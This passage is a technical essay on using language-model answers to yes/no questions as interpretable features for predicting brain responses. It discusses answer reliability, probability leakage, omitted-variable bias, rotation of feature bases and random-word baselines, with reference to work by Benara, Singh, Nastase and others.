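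For $w = 7.5$, this exceeds 0.5 when $p$ is above 1/8.5, or about 12%. With the usual threshold of 0.5, a 1 in the answer vector therefore means roughly "at least a 12% chance of yes". The threshold would have to be about 0.88 for a 1 to mean "more likely yes than no". But Sun and colleagues found that higher thresholds make the similarity scores worse. Apparently some of the doubtful yes answers help the program compare texts, even though a reader would reject them.

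Yes answers may be even less reliable on ordinary texts. The answerer says yes in about 4% of the cases where it should say no. If only 1% of texts should get a yes and both error rates stay the same, about one yes in five will be right. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the answerer should make fewer mistakes on texts about unrelated subjects, but it shows how much the 74% depends on drawing half the sample from the question's own cluster.

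All these figures measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini, not with the truth. If GPT-4o-mini is right 90% of the time, an answerer that agrees with it 96% of the time is right between 86% and 94% of the time.

### Information that leaks through probabilities

Some systems record the probability of a yes instead of 0 or 1, as the chest X-ray system did. This usefully preserves doubt, but a probability can also carry information other than the answer to the question. Suppose neither of two texts mentions a hospital, but one is about a nursing exam and the other about football. The answerer might give "Does the text mention a hospital?" a probability of 0.10 for the first and 0.01 for the second. A regression can use that difference, and the weight on "hospital" then partly reflects medicine in general, which researchers call leakage.

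In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits. They trained one network to estimate the probability that an image shows a 4 and the probability that it shows a 5. A second network had to predict from these two numbers alone whether the digit was even. The images included no 4s or 5s, so the correct answer to both questions was always no, and the second network should have been right half the time. Instead, it was right 69% of the time, because the probabilities depended on how far an image lay from the boundary of the 4s or the 5s, which revealed roughly where it lay among all the images.

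*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the probabilities $\hat a$ give about the target $Y$ beyond what the yes/no answers $a$ already give:

$$I(Y; \hat a \mid a) = H(Y \mid a) - H(Y \mid \hat a, a).$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about $Y$. In the digit experiment, the yes/no answers are the same for every image and leave one bit of uncertainty, so everything the second network learned was leakage.

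One remedy is to use yes/no answers instead of probabilities. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), a classifier did well on artificial data when given the probabilities of concepts that were uninformative by design. With yes/no values, its accuracy fell to nearly 0.5, as it should. To keep some information about the network's uncertainty, the same paper proposes running the network repeatedly with random variations, converting each answer to 0 or 1, and averaging the results. Researchers could do the same with a language model's answers to several prompts.

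Yes/no answers don't remove the problem when there are many of them. Mahinpei and colleagues also replaced the two concepts with 100 random, meaningless divisions of the images. The yes/no values predicted whether a digit was even or odd with 78% accuracy, and the probabilities did so with 92% accuracy.

For text questions, the closest evidence comes from the brain study, where Benara and colleagues tested their trained answerer with both yes/no answers and probabilities. Probabilities raised the average test correlation from 0.111 to 0.113, but only one of the three listeners improved (0.132 to 0.142). The gain could reflect leakage or a legitimate use of the answerer's uncertainty. Because it is so small, yes/no answers seem the better choice.

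*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is desirable. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and a model restricted to them can lose a lot of accuracy. The paper also argues that suitable training lets a model use leaked information and still respond correctly when an expert corrects one of the concepts. This is a good argument for allowing leakage in a diagnostic tool that mainly needs to be accurate, but it is much weaker in neuroscience, where the weights themselves are the finding.

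He adds that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This seems wrong for a weighted sum of yes/no answers, because the sum accounts for the whole prediction even when it doesn't fully explain the outcome.

### Selecting questions by how well they can be answered

Benara and colleagues write that the language model should be able to answer the chosen questions accurately, but their elastic net selects questions based only on prediction. Random mistakes weaken a question's predictions, so the elastic net penalises them indirectly, but it may reward systematic mistakes that improve prediction. The CQG quality score measures whether the answers separate clusters, not whether they are accurate.

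A direct check is to have two models answer the same question about a sample of texts and see how often they agree. Because yes is often rare, the measure should allow for chance. Cohen's kappa does this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of texts on which the models agree and $p_e$ is the share expected if each gave the same number of yeses at random. Perfect agreement gives 1. A model that always answers no gets 0, even if it agrees with the other on 95% of texts. These are invented counts for 1,000 texts:

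| Question | Both yes | Only one yes | Both no | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text mention a date? | 40 | 10 | 950 | 99.0% | 0.88 |
| Does the text convey unease? | 5 | 45 | 950 | 95.5% | 0.16 |

Kappa shows that the models almost never answer yes to the unease question for the same text, so that question should be reworded or dropped. Agreement alone makes both questions look reliable.

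The same calculation works for one model and two wordings. Benara and colleagues already had answers from two models and two prompts. Averaging them improved prediction slightly but hid the disagreements, which they could have used to identify unreliable questions without collecting more answers.

The rewordings should be plain paraphrases, because asking whether the answerer disagrees mostly tests how it handles negation. In Braun's data, Llama-3.3-70B rejected 62% of the claims when asked whether it agreed and 92% when asked whether it disagreed. It therefore contradicted itself on at least 30% of the claims, but that doesn't mean 30% of the questions are bad.

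Agreement between models doesn't show that their answers are correct. On the question about math research, the models made the same mistake, so comparing their answers would have made the question look better than it was. Ranking questions by agreement would also favour superficial ones, such as whether a text contains a number, over questions about irony. It's safer to set a minimum level of agreement, and to try a clearer wording before dropping a question that falls below it. Questions that rarely get a yes need a sample with extra texts that are likely to get one, because a kappa based on three or four yeses is unreliable.

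A person should then read some of the texts on which the models disagree and some on which they agree. The disagreements should show whether the question is vaguely worded, the text doesn't contain the answer, or one model is wrong, and each problem needs a different fix. Reading texts on which the models agree is the only way to catch a mistake they all share.

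## What does a representation miss when no one asked the right question?

Even perfectly accurate answers cover only what the questions asked about. If a brain area responds to mentions of people and no question asks about people, the model lacks that information. It may also attribute the area's response to another question, so a reader can misinterpret the questions that were included.

### The limit set by the pool

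If two texts have the same answer vector, every model that uses only the answers must make the same prediction for both. Suppose four texts have identical answers, and a voxel's responses to them are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The model can do no better than predict the average, 1, and be wrong by 1 every time. More generally, the variance of a response $Y$ is the sum of two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}\big(E[Y \mid v_Q(X)]\big) + E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid v_Q(X))\big].$$

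Texts with identical answers form a group, and the response varies both between groups and within them. Even the best possible model of the answers explains only the differences between the groups' average responses. The answers contain no information about the variation within groups. A new question can reduce that variation by splitting a group. Pruning questions can only merge groups, so it never reduces the variation within them.

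With hundreds of questions, few texts have exactly the same answers, and the limit on linear models matters more. Linear models can express only weighted sums of the answers, so the earlier example of surprise needed an extra column that multiplied two answers. If nothing in the existing answers indicates whether a text mentions people, no such product will help, and someone has to write a question about it.

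### A missing question changes the other weights

Suppose a voxel's response is 2 when a text mentions people and 0 otherwise, but the pool contains only the question "Does the text describe a journey?" People appear in 80% of the texts about journeys and 30% of the others. The average response is therefore 1.6 for journey texts and 0.6 for the rest, so least squares gives the journey question a weight of 1.0, even though journeys have no effect on this voxel. If we add "Does the text mention people?", the weights become 2 for people and 0 for journeys.

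Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. If $\beta_J$ and $\beta_P$ are the weights when both questions are present, leaving out the people question changes the journey question's weight to

$$\beta_J + \beta_P\,\big(P[\text{people} \mid \text{journey}] - P[\text{people} \mid \text{no journey}]\big) = 0 + 2 \times (0.8 - 0.3) = 1.0.$$

More data of the same kind would only make us more confident in the misleading value. The sign of the weight can be misleading too. If people appeared in 30% of journey texts and 80% of the others, the weight would be −1.0, and journeys would seem to suppress the response.

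The test correlation does not reveal the mistake. If half the texts describe journeys, the journey question alone has a correlation of about 0.50 with the response, far above the averages in the brain studies, and the correlation would be just as high on new texts of the same kind. The mistake would show up only in a collection where people are equally common in texts with and without journeys, because there the question's weight would fall to zero.

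One of the 35 questions that Singh and colleagues selected is about journeys. They compared each question's map of weights from fMRI with its map from electrode recordings. Overall, the maps agreed better than chance, but for the journey question they were negatively correlated. Singh and colleagues think the electrodes probably covered too little of the relevant cortex, and Nastase adds that the single podcast used for the electrode recordings may be too narrow a sample. A missing question could also produce this result, because the journey question's weight depends on what else happens during the journeys in a particular story. We can't tell from the published correlations which explanation is right.

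### Comparing the questions with a black-box embedding

If a black-box embedding predicts the same responses better than the questions do, the questions probably lack something useful, as CQG's large deficit in retrieval suggests. But the questions can predict better than the embedding and still miss a lot. Suppose they explain 4% of a voxel's variation. An embedding might contain enough information to explain 6%, but require so many weights that errors in estimating them reduce this to 3% on new stories.

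Fitting both together is more informative. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery*, compared pairs of representations by fitting three regressions for each voxel: one on each representation and one on the two combined. For questions $Q$ and an embedding $E$, the share of variance unique to each on held-out stories is

$$U_E = R^2_{Q+E} - R^2_Q, \qquad U_Q = R^2_{Q+E} - R^2_E.$$

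If the questions explain 4%, the embedding 5% and both together 6%, then the embedding explains 2% that the questions don't, the questions explain 1% that the embedding doesn't, and they share 3%. Antonello and Huth argue that language-model features predict brain responses well because they capture a wide variety of linguistic phenomena. That breadth also makes them a good standard for judging a list of questions.

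In the joint regression, a penalty strong enough to control thousands of embedding dimensions may be too strong for 35 questions. With a badly chosen penalty, the joint model can predict new stories worse than the questions alone, which would make the embedding's unique share negative. Banded ridge regression, which Nastase recommends, gives each group of features its own penalty.

The embedding's share can be positive even when no question is missing. The right question may have been asked but answered wrongly, and the embedding helps correct the answers. The embedding may also contain a combination of answers that a weighted sum can't express, as in the surprise example. We can check for the first by using a more accurate answerer and for the second by adding products of answers. The test can't detect anything that both representations lack. If only the speaker's tone makes a sentence sarcastic,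 neither questions about the transcript nor an embedding of it will capture the sarcasm.

### Finding out what is missing

A unique share of 2% says nothing about which question to add. The errors can help, as the journey example shows when the people question is absent:

| Text | Response | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journey with people | 2 | 1.6 | +0.4 |
| Journey without people | 0 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
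| No journey, people | 2 | 0.6 | +1.4 |
| No journey, no people | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

Every text that mentions people has a positive error, and every other text has a negative one. Anyone who sorted the texts by error would have a good chance of noticing this pattern. In real brain data, many large errors are noise, so it might work better to sort the texts by the difference between the joint model's prediction and the question model's. Predictions for new texts don't contain the noise in the responses to those texts. But this method would find only content that the embedding contains.

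Researchers have used black-box models to suggest distinctions they hadn't thought of. Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* (2026) describes one such method, generative causal testing. Researchers take a model that predicts a brain region's response from language-model features, and find the short phrases for which it predicts the strongest response. A language model summarises what these phrases have in common as a candidate explanation, then writes new stories based on it. People read the stories in a scanner, and the explanation fails if the stories don't raise the region's response above its response to other text.

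The method identified small prefrontal regions that responded to dialogue, to clock times such as "one o'clock", and to measurements such as "50 feet". According to Microsoft Research, nobody had looked for these distinctions before. The 29 questions that Benara and colleagues kept already covered dialogue, specific times and numerical information, but for times and measurements they covered only the broad subject. A voxel that responds only to measurements would get some weight on the broad question about numerical information, and a reader might conclude that it responds to numbers of every kind.

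### Completeness scores

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a single number for how much of a classifier's behaviour a set of concepts can account for. They keep the classifier's final layers but replace the input to those layers with whatever a small trained network can reconstruct from the concepts alone. The completeness score is

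$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{chance}}},$$

where $A_{\text{concepts}}$ is the best accuracy obtainable this way, $A_{\text{model}}$ is the original classifier's accuracy, and $A_{\text{chance}}$ is the accuracy of guessing. If these are 80%, 90% and 50%, the score is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

The score can be 0 even when the set contains 19 of the 20 relevant concepts. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, a classifier outputs yes when an odd number of independent concepts are present, each of which occurs half the time. All the concepts together score 1. If any one is missing, the rest score 0, because the missing concept is equally likely to make the total odd or even.

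The score can also be too generous. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves that, with one yes/no concept $c$ and a yes/no classifier $h$, both coded as +1 and −1, the accuracy from the concept alone is

$$\frac12 + \frac12 \sum_{\ell = \pm 1} \big|E[h \mid c = \ell]\big| \, P[c = \ell].$$

Suppose a classifier perfectly detects whether a text mentions people, and we explain it using only the journey question. The average of $h$ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for journey texts and 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 for the others. If half the texts are about journeys, the accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 75%, and the completeness score is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The journey question therefore counts as half complete, although it isn't about people.

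Completeness is also relative to a particular classifier. If the classifier ignores irony, a set of questions can score 1 without asking about irony. Yeh and colleagues mention a version that instead measures how well the concepts predict a dataset's labels, but it still ignores anything irrelevant to those labels. A high score also doesn't show that the concepts mean anything. In an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues on handwritten digits, 100 random divisions of the images predicted the label fairly well.

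### Reliable responses that a model fails to predict

The original completeness score and the comparison with an embedding can reveal missing content only if another model contains it. Repeated measurements don't have this limitation. If a voxel responds in much the same way each time a person hears a sentence, the response isn't just noise, and a model that can't predict it is missing something.

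In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) studied the brain responses of eight people who had heard 200 varied sentences, three times each, in a high-field scanner. Earlier research had summarised these responses by how difficult a sentence is to process and how abstract its meaning is. But some voxels, which Lepori and colleagues call "Ghost" voxels, responded reliably and had almost no correlation with either dimension. Asking only about difficulty and abstractness would have revealed almost nothing about what these voxels respond to.

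To interpret the Ghost voxels, the researchers used features from a sparse autoencoder trained on a language model. They examined 160 of the voxels, 20 from each person, and found a group of 32 that the same features could predict. These features respond to relationships and emotions, people involved in events, and possessive pronouns such as "his" and "their". As in the journey example, the representation was missing information about people.

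They then looked for the same pattern in 1,490 other Ghost voxels, without restricting the search to any part of the left hemisphere. Five of the eight people had more than three matching voxels. In those five, 143 of the 178 matching voxels (80%) were near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, in an area that earlier studies link to reasoning about other people's thoughts. Among voxels that the features predicted well but with a different pattern of weights, only 20 of 86 (23%) were in that area, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of the analysis. However, it didn't appear clearly in the other three people, and none of the eight did a separate task to locate the area in their own brain.

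Many Ghost voxels remained unexplained because the language-model features also predicted them poorly. Comparing the questions with that language model would therefore not have shown that anything was missing in those voxels. Their reliability does show that something is missing, but it doesn't show what they respond to, which could be the sound of the recording rather than anything in the text.

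Lepori and colleagues also found that their features predicted responses in the brain's language areas better than question-based features from Benara and colleagues' method. Surprisal, which they included in their model, may account for part of the advantage. It measures how improbable a sentence's words are according to a language model. For the voxels that responded most strongly to difficult sentences, surprisal alone predicted about as well as surprisal combined with thousands of other features. None of the 29 questions that Benara and colleagues list is about how predictable the wording is, although "Is the sentence grammatically complex?" comes close.

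One of the two features that the models selected most often in the language areas tracks how many pieces the language model splits a sentence into. All the sentences had the same number of words, so more pieces meant rarer words. A question about whether a sentence contains rare words would be easy to write, but writers focused on topics and emotions may not think of it.

### From 7% below LLaMA to 12% above

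Two studies compared questions with features from LLaMA, a family of language models, and reached opposite results. In 2024, the full pool of questions from Benara and colleagues did 5% better than BERT, an older language model, but 7% worse than the best LLaMA model. In 2025, Singh and colleagues reported that just 35 questions did 12.0% better than LLaMA with all the training data. Taken at face value, the first result means that the questions missed something LLaMA contains, while the second means that the 35 questions missed nothing important.

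The first result is less clear than the 7% makes it look. A LLaMA model's score depends on which layer supplies the features and how many delayed copies of them the regression receives. In Benara and colleagues' tables, LLaMA's average varies from 0.085 to 0.121 with these choices, a much larger difference than either 7% or 12%. With eight delayed copies, the questions averaged 0.116 and no single LLaMA layer averaged more than 0.111. With four copies, the best LLaMA layers averaged 0.121. Each additional copy adds a weight for every feature, which is a bigger problem for an embedding with thousands of dimensions. The 7% comes from choosing the settings separately for each person by cross-validation.

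Nastase raises several objections to the second comparison, one of which is that the result differs between people. The questions did better for two of the three original listeners, and LLaMA did clearly better for the third. Whole-brain maps also show that each model predicts some voxels better than the other does. He therefore advises against making the average the main result. In the 2024 study, by contrast, LLaMA's advantage was consistent across the same number of listeners.

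Nastase also objects that LLaMA received only the ten words before each moment of the story. Singh and colleagues chose this limit so that LLaMA and the answerer would receive the same text. The limit makes sense for comparing two ways of describing a short excerpt, but it doesn't test everything LLaMA could contribute, because a language model can use a much longer context. Nastase considers the limit a clear handicap, though he doesn't expect longer contexts to help greatly.

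His third objection is that reducing each person's responses to 100 summary components may favour a model with few features. Some direct evidence supports this. Results from two listeners favoured the questions, but for one of them this was no longer true when the analysis used all the voxels. The components could also hide the fact that the model is missing questions that matter only to small regions.

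The ten-word limit and the 100 components can't by themselves explain why the result reversed, because Benara and colleagues used both in 2024, when LLaMA won. These settings could have held LLaMA back in both studies. The result more likely reversed because the question model had shrunk to 35 features and the average now included five people with much less data. Both changes favour the questions over a large embedding.

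Nastase also points out that the test responses are averages over five or ten hearings of the same story. Averaging reduces noise, but it also obscures whatever the brain does only on a first hearing, such as making sense of something new, so he asks for results from the first hearing alone. He doesn't expect any of his objections to change the results dramatically. He would accept the claim that the 35 questions perform on par with LLaMA and are easier to interpret, which seems a fair reading of the evidence.

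To find out whether the questions miss something that LLaMA contains, researchers would have to fit the two together and measure the variance unique to each. Neither percentage shows this, and Nastase is surprised that Singh and colleagues didn't run the joint fit. If LLaMA added nothing in any reliable voxel, the case for the 35 questions would be much stronger than a 12% lead makes it. Otherwise, researchers could look for new questions in the regions where LLaMA did add something.

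### Electrode recordings

Singh and colleagues also tested their questions on electrocorticography (ECoG), which records the brain's electrical activity directly through electrodes placed in or on the brain and follows changes far faster than fMRI can. *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Explain and Enhance the Brain Encoding Performance* (2025) describes the recordings, which come from nine patients with epilepsy who listened to 30 minutes of a podcast. Of the 1,330 electrodes, 1,268 had a precise enough location and a clean enough signal to use.

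The answerer answered the 35 questions about each word alone, with 1.5 seconds of context, and with 3 seconds of context, which gave 105 features. Singh and colleagues then added spectral features, which describe how much energy the sound has at different frequencies. They report that this combined model roughly matched features from the language model GPT-2 XL at many time lags, and outperformed grammatical features, word embeddings, and spectral features alone.

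Their abstract goes further, saying that the 35-question model outperforms existing baselines in both fMRI and ECoG. Microsoft's *automated brain explanations*, the project's web page, repeats the claim and adds that the baselines include black-box models. This overstates the ECoG result, because the model that did well also used sound and only roughly matched the language model.

Nastase notes that the questions alone predict ECoG about as poorly as the grammatical features and word embeddings do. Since adding the spectral features improves the predictions considerably, he concludes that those features account for much of the performance. He also reports that LLaMA and GPT features each outperform the spectral features, and that adding the spectral features to LLaMA helps only a little. The August 2025 text doesn't list LLaMA among the ECoG baselines, so he was probably reviewing a different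 version. A fairer comparison would add the spectral features to both the questions and the baselines, or to neither.

The choice of electrodes may also matter. Singh and colleagues averaged results over 166 electrodes, which they selected by the minimum performance across all the models. If this means every model had to reach some threshold, the selection left out electrodes that only a language model predicts well, which are where missing questions would be most apparent.

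Singh and colleagues appear not to have published a reply to the April 2026 review. Microsoft Research published an article on generative causal testing two months later, but it doesn't cover the ECoG results or the comparison with LLaMA.

In ECoG, the questions certainly miss sound, among other things, because a transcript doesn't contain it. But LLaMA and GPT-2 XL also work from the transcript, and they predict much better than the questions do. They may capture sound indirectly, because their features help identify the current word, which largely determines the speech sounds the patient hears. The question "Does the input mention a specific location?" has the same answer for "Paris" and "Connecticut", although they sound nothing alike.

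Singh and colleagues chose the 35 questions for their ability to predict fMRI, which is too slow to register most differences between single words. Some of the 571 discarded questions might predict ECoG well, so the poor result for the 35 questions alone doesn't show that the original pool was inadequate. Testing all 606 questions on the podcast would show how much of the loss comes from discarding questions and how much from never having written the right ones.

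## Does accurate prediction show that the chosen questions are the right ones?

In the journey example, the list lacked the question that described what the voxel responded to, but another question still predicted its responses fairly well. Even when no question is missing, different lists can predict equally well but describe the brain differently. Singh and colleagues and their reviewer Nastase disagree about how much this matters.

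### A testable theory or a convenient description?

Singh and colleagues treat each question as a verbal theory turned into a testable predictor. The theory loses support if its question doesn't improve predictions for new stories. When the question does improve them, its weights map where the theory applies, and researchers can refine the wording and test it again.

Some of the maps are persuasive because they match the known functions of brain regions, even though the regression used no information about those functions. The question about specific locations has high weights in three regions that earlier experiments linked to places: the retrosplenial cortex, the parahippocampal place area and the occipital place area. Questions about touch have high weights in the supramarginal gyrus, which contains an area that handles bodily sensation.

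In his *Open review of Singh, Antonello and colleagues*, Nastase replies that the questions are one of many possible bases, or sets of axes, for describing the same information. They suit experimenters, who think in words like "journey", but the brain may not use the same basis. He accepts that some voxels roughly track journeys, but doubts that the word explains what those voxels do or why. He notes that visual areas have positive weights for questions about sensation, texture and introspection, although the participants only listened, and asks what this could mean. In his view, the questions merely correlate with whatever a voxel encodes, just as language-model embeddings do.

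### The same predictions from different features

Nastase's main technical point is that rotating the features changes every weight without changing the predictions. Take two questions, "Does the text mention a place?" ($p$) and "Does the text mention time?" ($t$). Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new features, the difference $(p - t)/\sqrt2$ and the sum $(p + t)/\sqrt2$. This table describes an invented voxel that responds to places and ignores time:

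| The text mentions | Place | Time | Difference | Sum | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A place only | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Time only | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Weight** | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | |

With the original questions, the weights are 1 and 0, and we would call this a place voxel. With the rotated features, the weights are 0.71 and 0.71, and we would say that the voxel combines two kinds of information. Both descriptions predict the same response to every text. In general, if $V$ is the answer matrix, $\Theta$ the weights and $R$ any rotation,

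$$V\Theta = (VR)(R^\top \Theta).$$

Ridge regression can't choose between them either, because a rotation leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged (here 1 in both cases).

The lasso does distinguish between the questions and the rotated features, because it penalises the sum of absolute weights. For the place voxel, this sum is 1 with the questions and 1.41 with the rotated features, so the lasso favours the questions. But for a voxel with weights of 1 on both place and time, the sums are 2 and 1.41, so the lasso favours the rotated features. If nearly every voxel needed only a few questions from one list but many features from any rotation of it, that would be a good argument for the list. The selection methods described earlier don't test this, because they choose only among the columns of the answer matrix, without adding the rotated columns for comparison. They also choose one list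 for the whole brain. If the final model is a ridge regression on that list, as in Benara and colleagues' work, any rotation of the selected questions predicts exactly as well.

Singh and colleagues could answer that a value of −0.71 isn't the answer to any yes/no question, so the requirement that people can read each feature excludes most rotations. That's true, but it still leaves more than one readable list. Suppose a voxel's response is 1 when a text mentions an outdoor place, 0.5 when it mentions an indoor place, and 0 otherwise, and no text mentions both kinds. Two pairs of questions predict this perfectly:

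| Pair | Question | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| First | Does the text mention an outdoor place? | 1 |
| First | Does the text mention an indoor place? | 0.5 |
| Second | Does the text mention any place? | 1 |
| Second | Does the text mention an indoor place? | −0.5 |

The indoor question has a positive weight in one pair and a negative weight in the other, although the voxel and the texts are the same. Both weights are correct because the first compares indoor places with no place at all, and the second compares them with outdoor places. A weight describes the effect of changing one answer while the others in the set stay the same, so interpreting the map for one question requires knowing the other questions in the set.

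### How well do the maps hold up?

Singh and colleagues checked their 35 maps in three ways. They first compared the maps with Neurosynth, which automatically collects the brain coordinates reported in brain-imaging papers, tags them with keywords from the abstracts, and tests how strongly each location is associated with each keyword. They found a plausible keyword for 27 of the 35 questions. For each of the three original listeners, they took the 10% of voxels that the model predicted best and correlated each question's weights with the Neurosynth map for its keyword. The average correlation was 0.17, and 26 of the 27 were positive.

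The maps broadly agree with earlier research, though a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to only about 3% of the variation. Loose matches between questions and keywords probably lowered the correlation. For example, the map for the time question's keyword may come from experiments on timing, such as judging an interval, rather than on language about time. A more demanding test would check whether each question's map matches its own keyword better than it matches the other 26 keywords. Agreement with earlier research also does little to answer Nastase's objection, because that research uses the same everyday categories that he questions.

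The second check used generative causal testing, which tests explanations with newly written stories. Microsoft explains on the project's web page that each paragraph emphasises one explanation while the story stays coherent, and that researchers average the responses to paragraphs that share an explanation. Singh and colleagues used about two hours of these stories with one listener. They reused responses from an earlier experiment with the same person when those responses matched a question reasonably well.

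Across the whole cortex, the average correlation between a question's weights and the responses to its paragraphs was 0.16, and 33 of the 35 correlations were positive. In the 943 voxels that the model predicted best (the top 1%), the average rose to 0.43, and eight questions were individually significant after correction for multiple tests. The rise makes sense because the weights in poorly predicted voxels are mostly noise. The researchers chose these voxels for how well the model predicted them, not for how well the weights matched the responses.

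This is the best of the three checks, because it uses new stories written to bring out a particular property. It supports claims such as "these voxels respond more to text about places", at least for some of the questions in one person. The other 27 questions aren't necessarily wrong, because two hours divided among 35 questions is only about three and a half minutes each. The two maps could also differ even if the model were perfect, because a weight is the effect of one answer with the other 34 held constant, whereas a paragraph about a market square probably also mentions people, colours and movement. A fairer test would have the answerer answer all 35 questions about each paragraph and compare the model's full prediction with the measured response.

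However, the full prediction is the same for any rotation of the questions, so even a perfect result wouldn't answer Nastase's objection. The experiment tests which texts make a voxel respond, and it can't show that "place" is the unit in which the brain stores the information.

For the third check, Singh and colleagues averaged two listeners' maps on a standard brain and compared the result with the third listener's map. The correlation averaged 0.30 and was significant for every question. Questions about communication, relationships and physical surroundings were among the most consistent. So the maps are more than noise or one person's peculiarities. But all three people heard stories from the same collection, so a misleading association in those stories, such as one between journeys and people, would distort everyone's maps in the same way. Rotated maps would also be consistent, because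 if three people have similar maps for place and time, the sums and differences of those maps are similar too.

Nastase asks what exactly the permutation test shuffles, because the answer affects how far we can trust the significance levels. Neighbouring voxels have similar responses, so a test that shuffled them one by one would make weak correlations look more convincing than they are. Singh and colleagues write that questions about communication strongly predict activity in the inferior temporal lobe, but Nastase doesn't see much there on the maps.

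Electrodes with large weights on "Does the input include dialogue?" lie mostly near the primary auditory cortex, which processes sound. Singh and colleagues treat this as a pattern of selectivity that the questions can reveal. But speakers often change their voice when they quote someone, so the electrodes may respond to the voice rather than to dialogue itself. The model's spectral features should absorb some of this effect, though perhaps not all of it.

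### Random words can predict well too

Research on images gives a more direct reason to distrust accuracy. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023), Yan, Wang and colleagues classified photographs using short descriptions written by GPT-3, such as features of a bird's plumage. They used CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and text into vectors, with an image's vector close to those of descriptions that fit it. They computed the cosine similarity between each photograph's vector and each description's vector, and a linear classifier predicted the photograph's label from these similarities.

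They then replaced the descriptions with strings of one to five random English words. On a collection of 200 bird species, 512 random strings did as well as 512 of GPT-3's descriptions. Reducing the number to 256 made little difference, but the accuracy of the random strings dropped sharply with 64.

The reason is the same as for rotation. Anyone who knows the sum and the difference of two numbers can work out both numbers, even if neither the sum nor the difference means anything to them. Similarly, CLIP represents a photograph by a vector $x$ of 512 numbers. If the rows of a matrix $T$ are the vectors of 512 phrases, then, apart from scaling, the photograph's scores are $s = Tx$. As long as no phrase's vector is a weighted sum of the others, $T$ has an inverse, and any classifier $Wx$ that works on the original vector has an exact equivalent that uses only the scores:

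$$Wx = (W T^{-1})\,s.$$

The phrases can be nonsense. Yan and colleagues suggest that random phrases work well because their vectors are nearly at right angles, which spreads the information evenly. For comparison, they combined random colours with "wings". The vectors for "red wings" and "yellow wings" point in similar directions, so these phrases did worse than the random phrases in large sets. They did better in small sets because wing colour is relevant to birds.

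This result matters for large question sets such as CQG's, whose trained answerer computes 9,614 answers from an embedding of 1,024 numbers. Suppose we replaced each question with a random direction in the embedding space, and recorded 1 if a text's vector pointed towards that direction and 0 if it pointed away. Two texts whose vectors are $\theta$ radians apart would differ on about $\theta/\pi$ of these answers. With 9,614 directions, the measured share would typically be within about half a percentage point of $\theta/\pi$, so the meaningless answers would rank pairs of sentences almost as the embedding does. The embedding itself outscores the CQG questions on sentence similarity, so a good score from thousands of answers is no evidence that the questions describe the texts.

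The argument is much weaker for 35 questions that a language model answers by reading the text. Thirty-five answers can't reconstruct an embedding with thousands of dimensions, and the answer to a question built on a random word ("Does the text mention a trombone?") would nearly always be no. The choice of features matters a great deal in small sets. With 32 descriptions, Yan and colleagues' selection method reached 60.3% on the birds, compared with 40.6% when the descriptions were sampled from the same pool.

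Later work on images confirms that the number of features matters. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) counted how many concepts it took to account for at least 95% of a prediction. Their real concepts predicted bird species better than random words when three to five were enough, but only about as well when predictions drew on ten or more. Even with few concepts, random words predicted species at well above chance.

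De Santis and colleagues also found a case where the meaning of the concepts made no difference. In an earlier method, an automatic labeller looked for each concept only in photographs of the species it was assigned to. A network trained on these labels mostly learned to recognise the species, whatever the concept was called. With random words as concepts, the method came close to the black-box model's accuracy using only one or two concepts per prediction. Limiting the number of features therefore doesn't stop meaningless concepts from predicting well if the concept labels reveal the species.

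No published test seems to have used random yes/no questions about text. The closest test compared ways of choosing the anchor texts that Wang and colleagues use in place of questions. Anchors that lie far apart generally gave the best results, but the choice again mattered less as the list grew, and with 800 anchors a random sample did about as well. Because the anchors were real texts and the values were similarities, we can't infer how nonsense questions would perform.

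### Readable features or just few features?

A short list can predict well simply because it is short, so Nastase asks for the control mentioned earlier, 35 dimensions selected from a language model's embedding. If these unnamed dimensions predicted as well as the questions, the questions would still be easier to understand, but their accuracy would not be evidence for the theories behind them. If the questions predicted better, the result would be harder to interpret, because the axes of an embedding are arbitrary. Single dimensions might predict badly even if 35 well-chosen combinations of them would predict well, so the control should include combinations, such as principal components.

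In the nearest published comparison, Lepori and colleagues used the lasso to select features for each voxel, then refitted the selected ones with ridge regression. They did this with the 2,304 ordinary dimensions of the language model Gemma 2 2B, and again with about 32,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, many of which people can describe in words. The two sets predicted about equally well, and in the language areas the lasso kept similar numbers of each. On average, it kept 18 of the sparse features per voxel. A small set of ordinary dimensions can therefore predict as well as a small set of mostly describable features, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either basis.

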